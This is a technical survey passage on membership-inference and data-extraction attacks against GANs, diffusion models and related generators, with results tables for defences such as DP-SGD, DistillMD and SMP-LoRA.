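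The latent loss matters most in the basic design. On face denoising, RoCGAN scored 0.834 for structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how closely an output resembles the true image, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the latent loss, the score fell to 0.787, below the 0.803 of an ordinary conditional GAN. Without the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, it fell only to 0.824. In a generator with a shortcut, the reconstruction losses mattered much more than the latent loss.

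### Results on noisy images

The main experiments used 64 × 64 pixel images. For faces, the team trained on 3.4 million celebrity photographs and tested on 202,500 from another collection. In the denoising task, the networks learned to restore images missing 25% of the values in each colour channel. The table shows the results when the test images were more damaged than the training images, or damaged in a new way.

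| Damage to the test image | Conditional GAN (SSIM) | RoCGAN (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of values missing, as in training | 0.803 | 0.834 |
| 35% missing | 0.765 | 0.821 |
| 50% missing | 0.664 | 0.768 |
| 25% missing and 10% of pixels black | 0.760 | 0.816 |
| 25% missing and 25% of pixels black | 0.611 | 0.721 |
| 25% missing and a small adversarial change | 0.756 | 0.805 |

RoCGAN's lead over the ordinary network grew from 4% on familiar damage to 18% in the hardest case. An autoencoder of the same size scored 0.866 when given the undamaged photograph, which serves as a practical ceiling. On familiar damage, RoCGAN closed about half of the gap between the ordinary network and that ceiling.

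The gains varied more in other tests. In filling in face images with half their pixels blacked out, RoCGAN scored 0.804 against 0.801 for the ordinary network, and Chrysos and colleagues could not explain why the improvement was so small. With a deeper network and 75% of the pixels black, the gap widened to 0.818 against 0.707. On natural scenes, with only 4,900 training images, the paper's text reports an improvement of 10–13% for both tasks, but the scores in its table give 6% for denoising and 1% for filling in.

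The autoencoder pathway can also learn from target images that have no matching input. In one test, RoCGAN and the ordinary network both trained on 50,000 pairs of damaged and clean faces, and RoCGAN's autoencoder also trained on about three million unpaired faces. RoCGAN scored 0.829 on denoising, and the ordinary network scored 0.788.

### How it came to be listed with privGAN and PATE-GAN

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) survey attacks on GANs and variational autoencoders, and defences against them, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*. They describe privGAN, RoCGAN and PATE-GAN one after the other under the heading "Change model architecture", which groups defences by what the designer changes, not by the type of attack they counter. The survey covers both attempts to sabotage a model and attempts to extract confidential information from it.

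The survey's summary table makes a distinction that the heading does not. It lists privGAN and PATE-GAN as defences against membership inference, and RoCGAN as a defence against evasion attacks, in which someone alters a model's input to make it produce a bad output.

Even evasion was a minor topic in the 2018 paper. Chrysos and colleagues tried one simple attack, which shifts every input value slightly in the direction that increases the output's error, and wrote that neither network was designed to resist such attacks. Under the attack, RoCGAN's score fell by 0.03 and the ordinary network's by 0.05.

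### Whether the design could affect privacy

Resistance to noise and resistance to membership inference are separate properties. A hospital could train a RoCGAN to restore damaged scans, and the network could memorise one patient's scan so well that it returns the exact original from any damaged copy. The network would then be perfectly robust to noise in that patient's scan while also leaking the entire scan.

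The loss function does not discourage memorisation. A network that returned the exact target for every training input would reduce the content, feature-matching, autoencoder and latent terms to zero. It would also reach the optimum of the adversarial term, because its outputs would match the training pairs. When the damage has destroyed information, the network can return the exact target only by memorising it, because no general rule for restoring faces can recover a scar that the input no longer shows.

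Unlike a plain GAN's generator, RoCGAN's generator takes real records as input, and its content, autoencoder and latent losses give it gradients computed directly from real images. A differentially private discriminator would therefore not make a RoCGAN private. Discarding the second encoder doesn't help much either, because the published model keeps the shared decoder, which trained on every target image. If the owner adds unpaired photographs of people, the decoder trains on those too.

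RoCGAN might still reveal less than an ordinary conditional GAN about which records it was trained on. It restores unseen images better, and a model that generalises better may treat training records more like other records. The extra unpaired images could have the same effect. But Chrysos and colleagues reported scores only on test images, so the gap between training and test performance, which a membership attack exploits, is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a membership inference test of RoCGAN.

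### Membership attacks on image-translation models

The closest evidence comes from attacks on similar models. Shafran, Peleg and Hoshen (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks are Easier on Difficult Problems*, made the first such attacks on image-translation GANs. Their attacker has an input image x and its true output y, and can query the model but not look inside it. The attack takes three steps:

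1. Send x to the model once and measure the average pixel difference between its output and y. A small error suggests that the pair was in the training data.
2. Estimate how hard y is to predict. A simple linear model learns to predict the colours of 70% of the pixels in y from general-purpose image features, and its error on the other 30% is the difficulty score.
3. Subtract the difficulty score from the error in step 1, so that easy images don't cause false alarms.

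Step 2 serves the same purpose as the reference GAN in the earlier attacks by Chen, Yu and colleagues, but needs no extra data. The table gives AUROC for pix2pix, a standard image-translation GAN, and its high-resolution successor, pix2pixHD.

| Model | Task | Pixel error alone | With difficulty subtracted | Pixel error alone, model trained without content loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | Map to satellite photo | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.684 |
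| pix2pix | Street layout to street photo | 0.777 | 0.832 | 0.511 |
| pix2pixHD | Map to satellite photo | 0.957 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| pix2pixHD | Street layout to street photo | 0.960 | 0.991 | 0.566 |

The last column matters for RoCGAN because much of the leakage in these models comes from the content loss, which RoCGAN keeps at the weight pix2pix uses. RoCGAN also adds another pixel loss on the same target images, through the autoencoder.

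The effect of that second loss is hard to predict. Shafran and colleagues found that a model leaks more when its input leaves more of the output undetermined. Their pixel-error attack scored 0.507, about chance, against an autoencoder trained on faces, which only has to return its input. It scored 0.995 against a model that had to draw a whole face from a few landmark points. Rebuilding y from y may therefore add little leakage by itself. RoCGAN's main task lies between these extremes, and its leakage would probably depend on how the input is damaged, since an image missing a quarter of its values still determines most of the output but one with 75% of its pixels black doesn't.

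The size of the training set matters too. A RoCGAN trained on 3.4 million faces should memorise less than pix2pix trained on a few hundred buildings. The set of 4,900 natural scenes is closer in size to the training sets on which the attacks worked.

RoCGAN would also be convenient for an attacker to test, because in denoising the input is only a damaged copy of the target. An attacker who has someone's photograph can delete some of the pixels and see how well the model restores them, whereas attacking a map-to-photo model requires both the map and the photograph.

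Controlling the input gives an attacker an advantage. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to work out which lung scans had trained a GAN. Entrants had 10,000 of its synthetic images and 6,400 real scans labelled as used or unused, but couldn't query the model with a scan. None of the eight ranked entries did better than chance. The data and networks differ from those in the image-translation experiments, so this comparison can't show how much the input alone contributes. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) reports supporting evidence from newer models. When someone gives Stable Diffusion or Midjourney an image to rework, the output resembles the original more closely for training images than for matched images the model never trained on.

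### A defence made for image translation

Alvar, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a defence for this kind of model in *Membership Privacy Protection for Image Translation Models via Adversarial Knowledge Distillation*. The owner trains an ordinary image-translation GAN on the private pairs and keeps it secret. A new generator then learns to imitate the secret one on a separate set of input images, while a new discriminator tries to tell the two generators' outputs apart. The owner publishes only the new generator, which never trains on the private pairs.

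The team compared it with DP-SGD, adjusting the noise until both gave about the same protection against the pixel-error attack. Image error is scaled so that an all-black image scores 100, and lower is better.

| Defence | Buildings: attack AUROC | Buildings: image error | Streets: attack AUROC | Streets: image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 5.9 | 0.872 | 3.3 |
| Imitation by a new generator | 0.576 | 7.8 | 0.624 | 4.7 |
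| DP-SGD | 0.581 | 12.6 | 0.628 | 27.6 |

Adding noise to the finished images had almost no effect on the attack. Imitation without the new discriminator gave the same protection as the full method but produced worse images, with errors of 13.6 and 12.8. The protection therefore comes from the separation from the private pairs, while the discriminator improves image quality.

That protection is empirical and carries no differential privacy guarantee, because the secret generator, unlike PATE-GAN's teachers, adds no noise when it labels the new images. Alvar and colleagues also tested it only against the pixel-error attack, not the stronger version that subtracts difficulty. They took the separate input images from the same collections as the private data, and a hospital may have no such spare set.

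## Why these designs do not carry over to diffusion models and other generators

DPGAN, GS-WGAN, G-PATE and PATE-GAN all depend on the fact that a plain GAN's generator learns about real records only through the discriminator. Diffusion models, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and language models have no discriminator, and the network that makes the synthetic data also trains on the real data.

### What each network trains on

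A diffusion model learns to repair damaged records. Training picks a real record x, a noise level σ and random noise n of that typical size. The network D receives the damaged record x + n and has to return the original. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma,n}\big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\lVert D(x+n;\sigma)-x\rVert^2\big]$$

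Here λ(σ) sets the weight of each noise level and is unrelated to the λ in privGAN or PATE. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies D repeatedly at falling noise levels. Karras and colleagues needed 35 passes through the network for a CIFAR-10 image, far fewer than earlier designs needed.

A VAE's encoder turns each record into a short random code, and its decoder rebuilds the record from that code. The loss is the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that the owner can later generate new records by decoding random codes drawn from that curve. Only the decoder is needed after training, but it was trained to rebuild every real record.

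A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next, so the real text is both the input and the correct answer.

The table shows how the working parts of the GAN designs fare in each family.

| Part | Diffusion model | VAE | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the discriminator protects the generator (DPGAN) | Fails: no discriminator | Fails: no discriminator | Fails: no discriminator |
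| Noise on the gradient that reaches the generator (GS-WGAN, G-PATE) | Fails: the input is a damaged real record | Fails: the input is a code made from a real record | Fails: the input is real text |
| Teachers' noisy votes (PATE-GAN) | Poor fit: the answer is a whole image | Poor fit: the answer is a whole record | Possible, with one vote per word |
| Penalty for telling generators apart (privGAN) | Very expensive | Cheap, but works against the rebuilding loss | Needs a way around the choice of words |
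| DP-SGD | Works | Works | Works |

RoCGAN makes no privacy claim, so it has no privacy part to transfer.

### Post-processing needs a generator that never touches real data

The generator in a DPGAN never reads a real record, so the post-processing property of differential privacy lets the owner make it larger without adding noise. A diffusion model has no discriminator, and the published network itself trains on the real records. Noise therefore has to be added to the gradient of every parameter in that network, and the norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

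On small images, training a whole diffusion model privately takes little more noise than training only a GAN's discriminator privately. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn et al., 2022) trained a network of 1.75 million parameters on MNIST, almost the same size as the discriminator that Bie's team used. But the best diffusion model for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million parameters. Training a network that large would make the noise vector over seven times as long, because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

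GS-WGAN's method fails for a different reason. It adds noise to only one of the two factors in the generator's gradient, because the other doesn't depend on real data. The same split for a diffusion model gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = J_\theta D(x+n;\sigma)^{\top}\cdot 2\lambda(\sigma)\,\big(D(x+n;\sigma)-x\big)$$

The right factor shows how the output should change. The left factor, $J_\theta D$, shows how each parameter affects the output, and here it also depends on x, because the network's input is the damaged record. Adding noise only to the right factor would therefore leave the left one unprotected. The same is true of a VAE's decoder and of a language model. G-PATE does not carry over to these models for the same reason, since it protects only the feedback on the output.

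The post-processing property of differential privacy (DP) still holds for diffusion models, so an owner who trains one under DP can publish it and draw any number of samples from it without further privacy loss.

### The noise already inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models add noise to every training record, and many also add noise at each step of generation. Neither kind of noise gives a differential privacy guarantee by itself. The training loss compares the network's output with the original record, so the noise does not hide any of the record from the network.

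Noise during generation could hide a record's influence if there were a known limit on how much one record could shift the network's output. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, explain that nobody can calculate this limit for a trained network. They analysed a stand-in that replaces the network with a clipped average over the training records, for which the limit is easy to derive. The last few steps account for most of the stand-in's privacy loss because the sampler adds the least noise there. They state that this analysis gives no guarantee for a trained network.

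### PATE needs a question with few possible answers

PATE-GAN's votes need noise on only two numbers, because each question has two possible answers, "real" and "generated".

A diffusion teacher would naturally predict the clean image behind a noisy one, so its answer is a list of pixels. The owner could average the teachers' answers, but would have to add noise to every pixel. Suppose 1,000 teachers each return a 784-pixel image, clipped to length C. One record can completely change one teacher's answer, which moves the sum by up to 2C. For 10,000 such sums at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added to each would be about 21,000C long, while the sum itself is at most 1,000C long. GS-WGAN learned despite an even worse ratio of noise to signal, but only at ε = 10.

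The owner also has to find safe images for querying the teachers. Pure noise works at the highest noise levels, but at lower levels the student needs images that look almost real. Without public ones, it has to use its own unfinished samples, so it shares the main weakness of PATE-GAN's student, which learns nothing about regions that the generator doesn't reach. VAE teachers would have the same difficulty, because a decoder is trained to rebuild a particular record.

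Language models fit PATE better because teachers can vote on the next word, but a large vocabulary makes it easier for noise to change the result. With PATE's setting of λ = 0.05 on MNIST, the largest of ten noise values is typically about 44 votes. Among 50,000 words it is about 210, so a unanimous vote of 250 teachers would win only narrowly. A 500-word page also takes 500 votes, while PATE's student on MNIST needed 100 labels in all. Many sentences have several reasonable next words, which splits the teachers' votes, so each vote uses more of the privacy budget.

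### privGAN needs cheap gradients through samples, and several copies of the model

privGAN's penalty works only if the gradient can travel from the privacy discriminator, through the sample, to the generator's parameters. A GAN makes a sample in one pass, so this is cheap. Training a diffusion model never produces a finished sample. To apply the penalty, the owner would have to run the whole generation process, keep the intermediate results of every pass and carry the gradient back through all of them. That means 35 passes for a CIFAR-10 image in the design of Karras and colleagues, and 79 for a 64 × 64 image.

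A shortcut would be to show the privacy discriminator the output of a single denoising step. At low noise, that output is almost the real record, so the privacy discriminator could tell which part of the data it came from even if the model had memorised nothing. At high noise, the best possible output is close to the average image, which reveals little. Only intermediate noise levels would provide a useful signal.

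The penalty also conflicts with the main loss much more directly than in a GAN. If one photograph shows a man with an eyepatch, a GAN's generator can stop producing eyepatches and still fool its discriminator with other faces. A diffusion model has to restore that photograph every time it comes up in training, and leaving out the eyepatch increases its loss. A VAE has the same conflict, although its decoder makes a sample in one pass.

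A language model generates text by choosing words, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. An owner with N models could avoid the problem by calculating directly how far the models' probabilities for the next word differ, without a privacy discriminator.

All of these versions still need N copies of the model, each trained on 1/N of the data. That is practical for GANs with a few million parameters, but not for large language models. Training each copy on less data may also increase memorisation. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared GANs and diffusion models on brain scans and chest X-rays, and concluded that diffusion models trained on few patients or images are likely to memorise them.

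Some of privGAN's successors depend even more on a discriminator. PAR-GAN trains several discriminators against one generator, and MEGAN pushes the discriminator's score towards ½. Neither method has a counterpart in a diffusion model, which has no discriminator. MP-GAN's idea is easier to transfer because its extra network predicts membership from another network's internal activations, which every neural network has.

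### DP-SGD carries over

DP-SGD needs only a loss that splits into one term per record, so that the algorithm can clip each record's gradient. All three families have such a loss. Chung and colleagues list a version of DP-SGD for VAEs, and Dockhorn and colleagues cite several groups that have trained or fine-tuned large language models with DP-SGD.

Dockhorn and colleagues argue that DP-SGD suits diffusion models better than GANs. A GAN has to keep two networks in balance, which the noise added by DP-SGD upsets, as Bie's team later showed. A diffusion model trains one network with a simple squared-error loss. Each denoising step is also easier than generating a whole image at once, so the network can be smoother. They tested this last point only on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

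The method needed one change because a record's loss depends heavily on the noise level drawn at each training step. Ordinary training averages this out over a very large number of steps, which a privacy budget doesn't allow. Dockhorn and colleagues therefore make K noisy copies of each record, average the K losses and clip the gradient of the average. The record still contributes only one clipped gradient, so ε stays the same, while the variance of the loss falls in proportion to 1/K. On MNIST at ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 76.9 to 34.8, where lower is better, and raised classifier accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%.

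The mix of noise levels used in training also matters when the privacy budget is small. At ε = 0.2, a recipe that trained more often on very noisy images gave 84.4% classifier accuracy, compared with 49.2% for Karras and colleagues' recipe. The stated budgets don't include the privacy loss from trying such settings on the private data.

The resulting images were much closer to the real ones than those of any private GAN in the comparison. The table gives FID at ε = 10.

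| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with DP-SGD | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| DPGAN, retuned by Bie's team | 13.0 | 56.8 |
| GS-WGAN | 61.3 | 131.3 |
| G-PATE | 150.6 | 171.9 |
| DP-CGAN | 179.2 | 243.8 |

Convolutional classifiers trained on the diffusion model's MNIST digits were more accurate than the same classifiers trained on the real digits with DP-SGD (95.3% against 88.2% at ε = 1). For logistic regression, which has few parameters, training directly on the real digits was better.

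These are small images, and moving to harder ones was not straightforward. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) applied DP-SGD to their diffusion models on CIFAR-10, and training failed every time, even at ε of about 50. Clipping alone or noise alone was enough to make training fail.

### GANs and diffusion models without DP

*Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that results on GANs don't show how vulnerable diffusion models are, because the two generate data differently. *Model Will Tell* (2024) reports that the GAN-Leaks attack works on diffusion models only after adjustment.

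Carlini and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons of GANs and diffusion models. To test membership inference, they trained 256 models for each of three GAN designs, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. Their attack compares a record's score with its scores under models that did and didn't train on it. Even with access to the discriminator, the attack identified fewer than 30% of the GANs' training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The equivalent attack identified 50% for diffusion models.

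They also generated about a million images from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models and counted how many different training images came back as near-copies.

| Model | Type | FID | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
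| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

Models that generated better images tended to copy more training images, but image quality doesn't explain the whole difference. At the same FID, the diffusion model copied twice as many as the best GAN. This is most likely because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a diffusion model is trained to reconstruct its training images, whereas a GAN's generator never receives them.

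The GANs copied training images even though they learned through a discriminator. One of the team's own diffusion models had memorised 1,280 images, and a StyleGAN trained on half the data had memorised 361. The two models had memorised 244 of the same images, compared with about ten expected by chance, so some images are much easier to memorise than others for both kinds of model.

The benchmark by Chung and colleagues suggests the opposite. They attacked classifiers trained on synthetic images, using a small set of celebrity faces. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 1.2% of training records for a fine-tuned diffusion model and 1.4% for a GAN, and the diffusion model's images were also more useful. But the diffusion model was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge public collection, and the attacker had no access to either generator. The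 results therefore measure leakage through a classifier, while Carlini's team measured leakage from the generators themselves.

### The weak privacy that GAN samples have by default

The weak DP guarantee that Lin, Sekar and Fanti prove in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* needs no privacy method, but it covers only published samples and not the generator itself. For n samples from a GAN trained on m records, and ignoring the error from imperfect training, δ is just above

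$$\frac{2\,\Delta\,\Gamma}{\varepsilon(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}\cdot\frac{n}{m}$$

Δ is the largest value the discriminator can output. Γ measures how complex a combination of discriminators must be to express the difference between two generators.

The proof assumes that some combination of discriminators can express the difference between any two generators, that the discriminator's output is bounded, and that a small change in the discriminator's parameters causes only a small change in its output. The first assumption holds, for example, if the generator is an invertible network and the discriminator has two more layers than the generator. Even when all three assumptions hold, the result is useful only if the GAN trains almost perfectly, which real GANs don't.

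Even if 2ΔΓ is only 1, a synthetic dataset as large as the original has a δ of about 1.6 at ε = 1, and a δ above 1 gives no privacy guarantee. Lin and colleagues compare their result with publishing n real records chosen at random from the original m, which satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. A hospital that published a random 1% of its patient files unaltered would therefore have δ = 0.01. The GAN's guarantee improves with m at the same rate.

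Their result on membership inference is more encouraging. Even if an attacker can draw unlimited samples, the gap between the share of members correctly identified and the share of non-members wrongly identified as members has an upper bound proportional to $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of training records. Halving that bound requires 16 times as many records.

This default protection isn't special to GANs. *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (Wei, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) analyses diffusion models for tables of categories, such as diagnoses, and finds a guarantee of the same order. The guarantee assumes a well-trained network and covers one record in one particular dataset, so it is weaker than full DP. As in the stand-in that Cheng, Kim and Park studied, most of the leakage comes from the last few steps of generation.

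### Do private GANs leak less than private diffusion models?

Two models with the same ε have the same proven limit on privacy leakage, but one may leak more than the other within that limit. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues use a mathematical bound and an experiment to argue that GANs leak less than diffusion models.

The bound concerns stability, β, which is the most that the loss on any record can change when one training record is removed. It limits the attacker's advantage, the share of members caught minus the share of outsiders wrongly accused:

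$$\text{advantage} \le 2\,Q\,L_s\,\beta, \qquad \beta \le \frac{2LC}{m}\sum_t \alpha_t$$

Q is the highest density of the attack scores, $L_s$ is how strongly the score responds to the loss, and L is how strongly the loss responds to the network's parameters. C is the clipping limit, m is the number of records, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step t.

For a GAN, the bound uses the discriminator's L. For a diffusion model, the bound multiplies L by 2B, where B is the largest prediction error, and by the average of the weights λ(σ). Karras and colleagues use λ(σ) = 1/σ² + 4, which is about 4 for very noisy images and 250,000 for the least noisy ones. The weight averages about 200 over the noise levels used in training, so the diffusion model's bound is far larger. Sebag and colleagues also expect diffusion models to train for more steps.

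The large weights don't match the original recipe. Karras and colleagues apply λ(σ) to the error in the restored image, while Sebag and colleagues apply it to the error in the predicted noise, which is the image error divided by σ. Rewriting the original loss in terms of the noise error multiplies the weight by σ², which gives 1 + 4σ². This is close to 1 for slightly damaged images and averages about 7.5, not 200.

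The weight is exactly 1 at every noise level when measured on the network's raw output, because Karras and colleagues shrink the output at low noise levels and chose λ(σ) to cancel the shrinking. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that the weights are meant to keep gradients from all noise levels about equally large. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes λ(σ) as the usual weight for predicting noise, plus a constant.

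The weights are unnecessary for the argument because the attack score is the unweighted error. The proof first bounds the change in the weighted loss and then converts that into a change in the score. Bounding the score directly leaves out the weights, and the main difference between the two formulas is then the factor 2B.

The expected difference in training steps is also doubtful. At ε = 10, Bie's team trained their discriminator for 450,000 steps, while the diffusion model in this study trained for fewer than 85,000 (300 epochs in batches of 128 on at most half of MNIST).

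The proof also has a gap that affects both families. It compares two training runs, one with the record and one without, and assumes that they make identical updates whenever the batch doesn't contain that record. But once the runs' parameters differ, they compute different gradients even from the same batch. Even with a correct proof, a larger upper limit for diffusion models wouldn't show that they leak more.

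The case therefore rests on the experiment. Sebag and colleagues trained GANs with the recipe of Bie's team, once with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step and once with an adaptive number. They trained diffusion models with the method of Dockhorn's team. The attacker learned from 20 shadow models trained on the other half of MNIST.

| ε | GAN, fixed steps: AUROC | GAN, adaptive: AUROC | Diffusion: AUROC | GAN, fixed steps: FID | GAN, adaptive: FID | Diffusion: FID |
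|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 | not tested | 0.75 | 5.1 | not tested | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

At every privacy budget, the attack did better against the diffusion model, whose images were also at least as good as the GANs'. Better images don't fully explain the leakage, because the adaptive GAN at ε = 10 had better images than the diffusion model at ε = 5 and still leaked less, with an AUROC of 0.51 against 0.55. Without DP, however, the two families leaked about equally. The loss weights therefore don't easily explain the difference under DP, since they are the same with or without it.

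The gap is small at strict privacy budgets. At ε = 1, the attack on the diffusion model correctly identified 36% of members and misclassified 26% of non-members as members, an advantage of 10 percentage points. The DP guarantee allows up to 46. The table of attack results doesn't report variation between runs, so a difference of 0.03 in AUROC could be chance.

Part of the gap may come from the attacks, which also differed. Against GANs, a classifier judged each record from the discriminator's raw score. Against diffusion models, the attacker compared how likely a record's error would be if the record were in the training data and if it were not, a method that Sebag and colleagues call strong. When Carlini's team compared the two kinds of model, GANs leaked less even though they also faced the stronger method, but those models had no DP.

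The diffusion model was also much weaker than it could have been. To fit the training on one graphics processor, Sebag and colleagues shrank the network, and they used batches of 128 where Dockhorn's team had used 4,096. Its FID was 14.1 at ε = 10 and 72.9 at ε = 1, while Dockhorn's team had reached 5.0 and 23.4. These results therefore don't show whether a well-tuned private diffusion model would leak more or less.

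GANs are easier to protect in practice because the attack on them needs the discriminator, which the owner can delete after training. The attack on a diffusion model needs only the network that generates the images, so anyone who downloads the model can try it.

No study published by December 2026 appears to have repeated or disputed the comparison. The closest 2026 work, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, describes a contest in attacking synthetic tables and covers only diffusion models. It warns that the usual privacy check for such tables, the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest real one, misses leaks that membership inference attacks find.

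## How the same ideas have been rebuilt for other models

Diffusion models and language models have no discriminator to protect, so researchers have applied the ideas from the GAN designs to whichever network trains on the private data. As in GANs, splitting the data and training against a built-in attacker give only empirical protection, while adding noise to votes or gradients gives differential privacy (DP). A newer method, Private Evolution, also gives DP and needs only a generator's outputs.

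### Two diffusion models on separate halves

privGAN trains several generators on separate parts of the data and penalises them for being easy to tell apart. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Model Defense*, kept the split and dropped the penalty. They train two ordinary diffusion models, each on half of the private images, so that for any image there is one model that never trained on it. They use this in two ways:

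- DualMD keeps both models secret and lets them take turns during generation, with one model doing one denoising step and the other doing the next. If one model pulls a sample towards an image it has memorised, the other should pull it back.
- DistillMD trains a third model, the student, and the owner publishes only that one. The student trains on all the images, but its target for each image is the output of the model that did not train on it.

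These models predict the noise in a damaged image $x_t$, which amounts to predicting the clean image. DistillMD replaces the true noise in the loss with the other model's prediction:

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{other}}(x_t,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Alvar and colleagues' imitation defence for image translation works similarly to DistillMD but needs a spare set of input images. DistillMD instead uses each half of its data as the spare set for the other.

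The table shows how well SecMIA, a white-box attack, worked before and after the defence. Each test used half of the collection for training and split that half between two models, so each model saw only a quarter of the images.

| Dataset | AUROC, no defence | AUROC, DistillMD | Members identified at 1% false positives, no defence | Members identified at 1% false positives, DistillMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
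| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 35% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 45% | 2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.57 | 53% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 30% | 2% |

The student cost almost nothing in image quality. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 14.2, against 14.1 for the undefended model, while DualMD's was 21.4.

The separation isn't complete, which may be one reason the attack still beats chance. At high noise levels, damaged images from the two halves look alike, so the student learns roughly the average of both models' outputs, including those of the model that trained on the image. Neither model adds DP noise, so there is no formal limit on what a stronger attack could find.

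Text-to-image models also leak information about their training data through captions. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned Pokémon pictures until it overfitted, then ran a black-box attack that uses the captions. The attack's AUROC was 0.90 without a defence, 0.82 with DualMD and 0.66 with DistillMD. They then had another model write five more captions for each picture and drew one of the six at random in each epoch. This alone, without splitting the data, lowered the AUROC to 0.45.

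But varied captions did nothing against the white-box attack. The attack scored 0.99 on the undefended model and identified every training picture at a false-positive rate of 1%. DistillMD lowered that score to 0.44. Varied captions might be enough for an owner who publishes only pictures, but one who publishes the model also needs the split.

### An attacker inside the fine-tuning

Most owners of large diffusion models fine-tune a public model rather than train one from scratch. They often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. In *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built an attacker into this fine-tuning, starting from the 2018 classifier defence that privGAN had also adapted.

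Where privGAN's attacker looks at finished samples, Luo and colleagues' attacker, a small network h, looks at the model's denoising error ℓ(x) on a record and estimates the probability that the record is in the training set. It learns from half of the training records and an equal number of outside records, so the owner needs a reference set, as in MP-GAN. The attacker's success is

$$G = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{members}}[\log h(\ell(x))] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outsiders}}[\log(1-h(\ell(x)))]$$

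G is 0 for a perfect attacker and about −0.69 for one that always answers ½. The first version, MP-LoRA, minimises L + λG, where L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. It stopped the attack but badly degraded the images, because the training loss remained unstable.

Luo and colleagues trace the instability to the curvature of the combined loss. Training is more likely to converge when the curvature rises and falls with the gradient, and in MP-LoRA the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Their second version, SMP-LoRA, minimises a ratio instead:

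$$\frac{L}{1-\lambda G}$$

With the ratio, the correlation rose to 0.76 and the training loss fell steadily. Clipping or normalising the original version's gradients did not have the same effect.

The measurements are more convincing than the accompanying proof, which splits the curvature into several terms but leaves some of them unbounded for both objectives. The gradients suggest a simpler explanation. In the sum, the push against the attacker always has weight λ and G has no lower bound, so the model can keep lowering its loss by making the attacker confidently wrong while the images deteriorate. In the ratio, the weight of that push relative to the push for good images is λL/(1 − λG), which shrinks as the images improve and as the attacker gets worse.

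The table compares plain LoRA with both versions. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The FID values are on a much smaller scale than those for CIFAR-10, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

| Dataset | Method | FID | Attack success | Members identified at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | LoRA | 0.20 | 82.3% | 4.4% |
| | MP-LoRA | 2.10 | 51.7% | 2.2% |
| | SMP-LoRA | 0.32 | 52.0% | 4.5% |
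| Celebrity faces | LoRA | 0.52 | 87.8% | 66.8% |
| | MP-LoRA | 2.34 | 53.6% | 2.5% |
| | SMP-LoRA | 0.60 | 48.8% | 1.7% |
| Animal faces | LoRA | 0.39 | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| | SMP-LoRA | 0.51 | 56.0% | 12.0% |
| Everyday scenes | LoRA | 0.37 | 80.4% | 68.5% |
| | SMP-LoRA | 0.72 | 46.1% | 4.1% |

SMP-LoRA reduces image quality slightly on the faces and much more on the everyday scenes, where FID nearly doubles. The attack in these tests uses the same denoising error as the built-in attacker, which favours the defence. Luo and colleagues also report less leakage under a black-box attack and a white-box attack that uses gradients.

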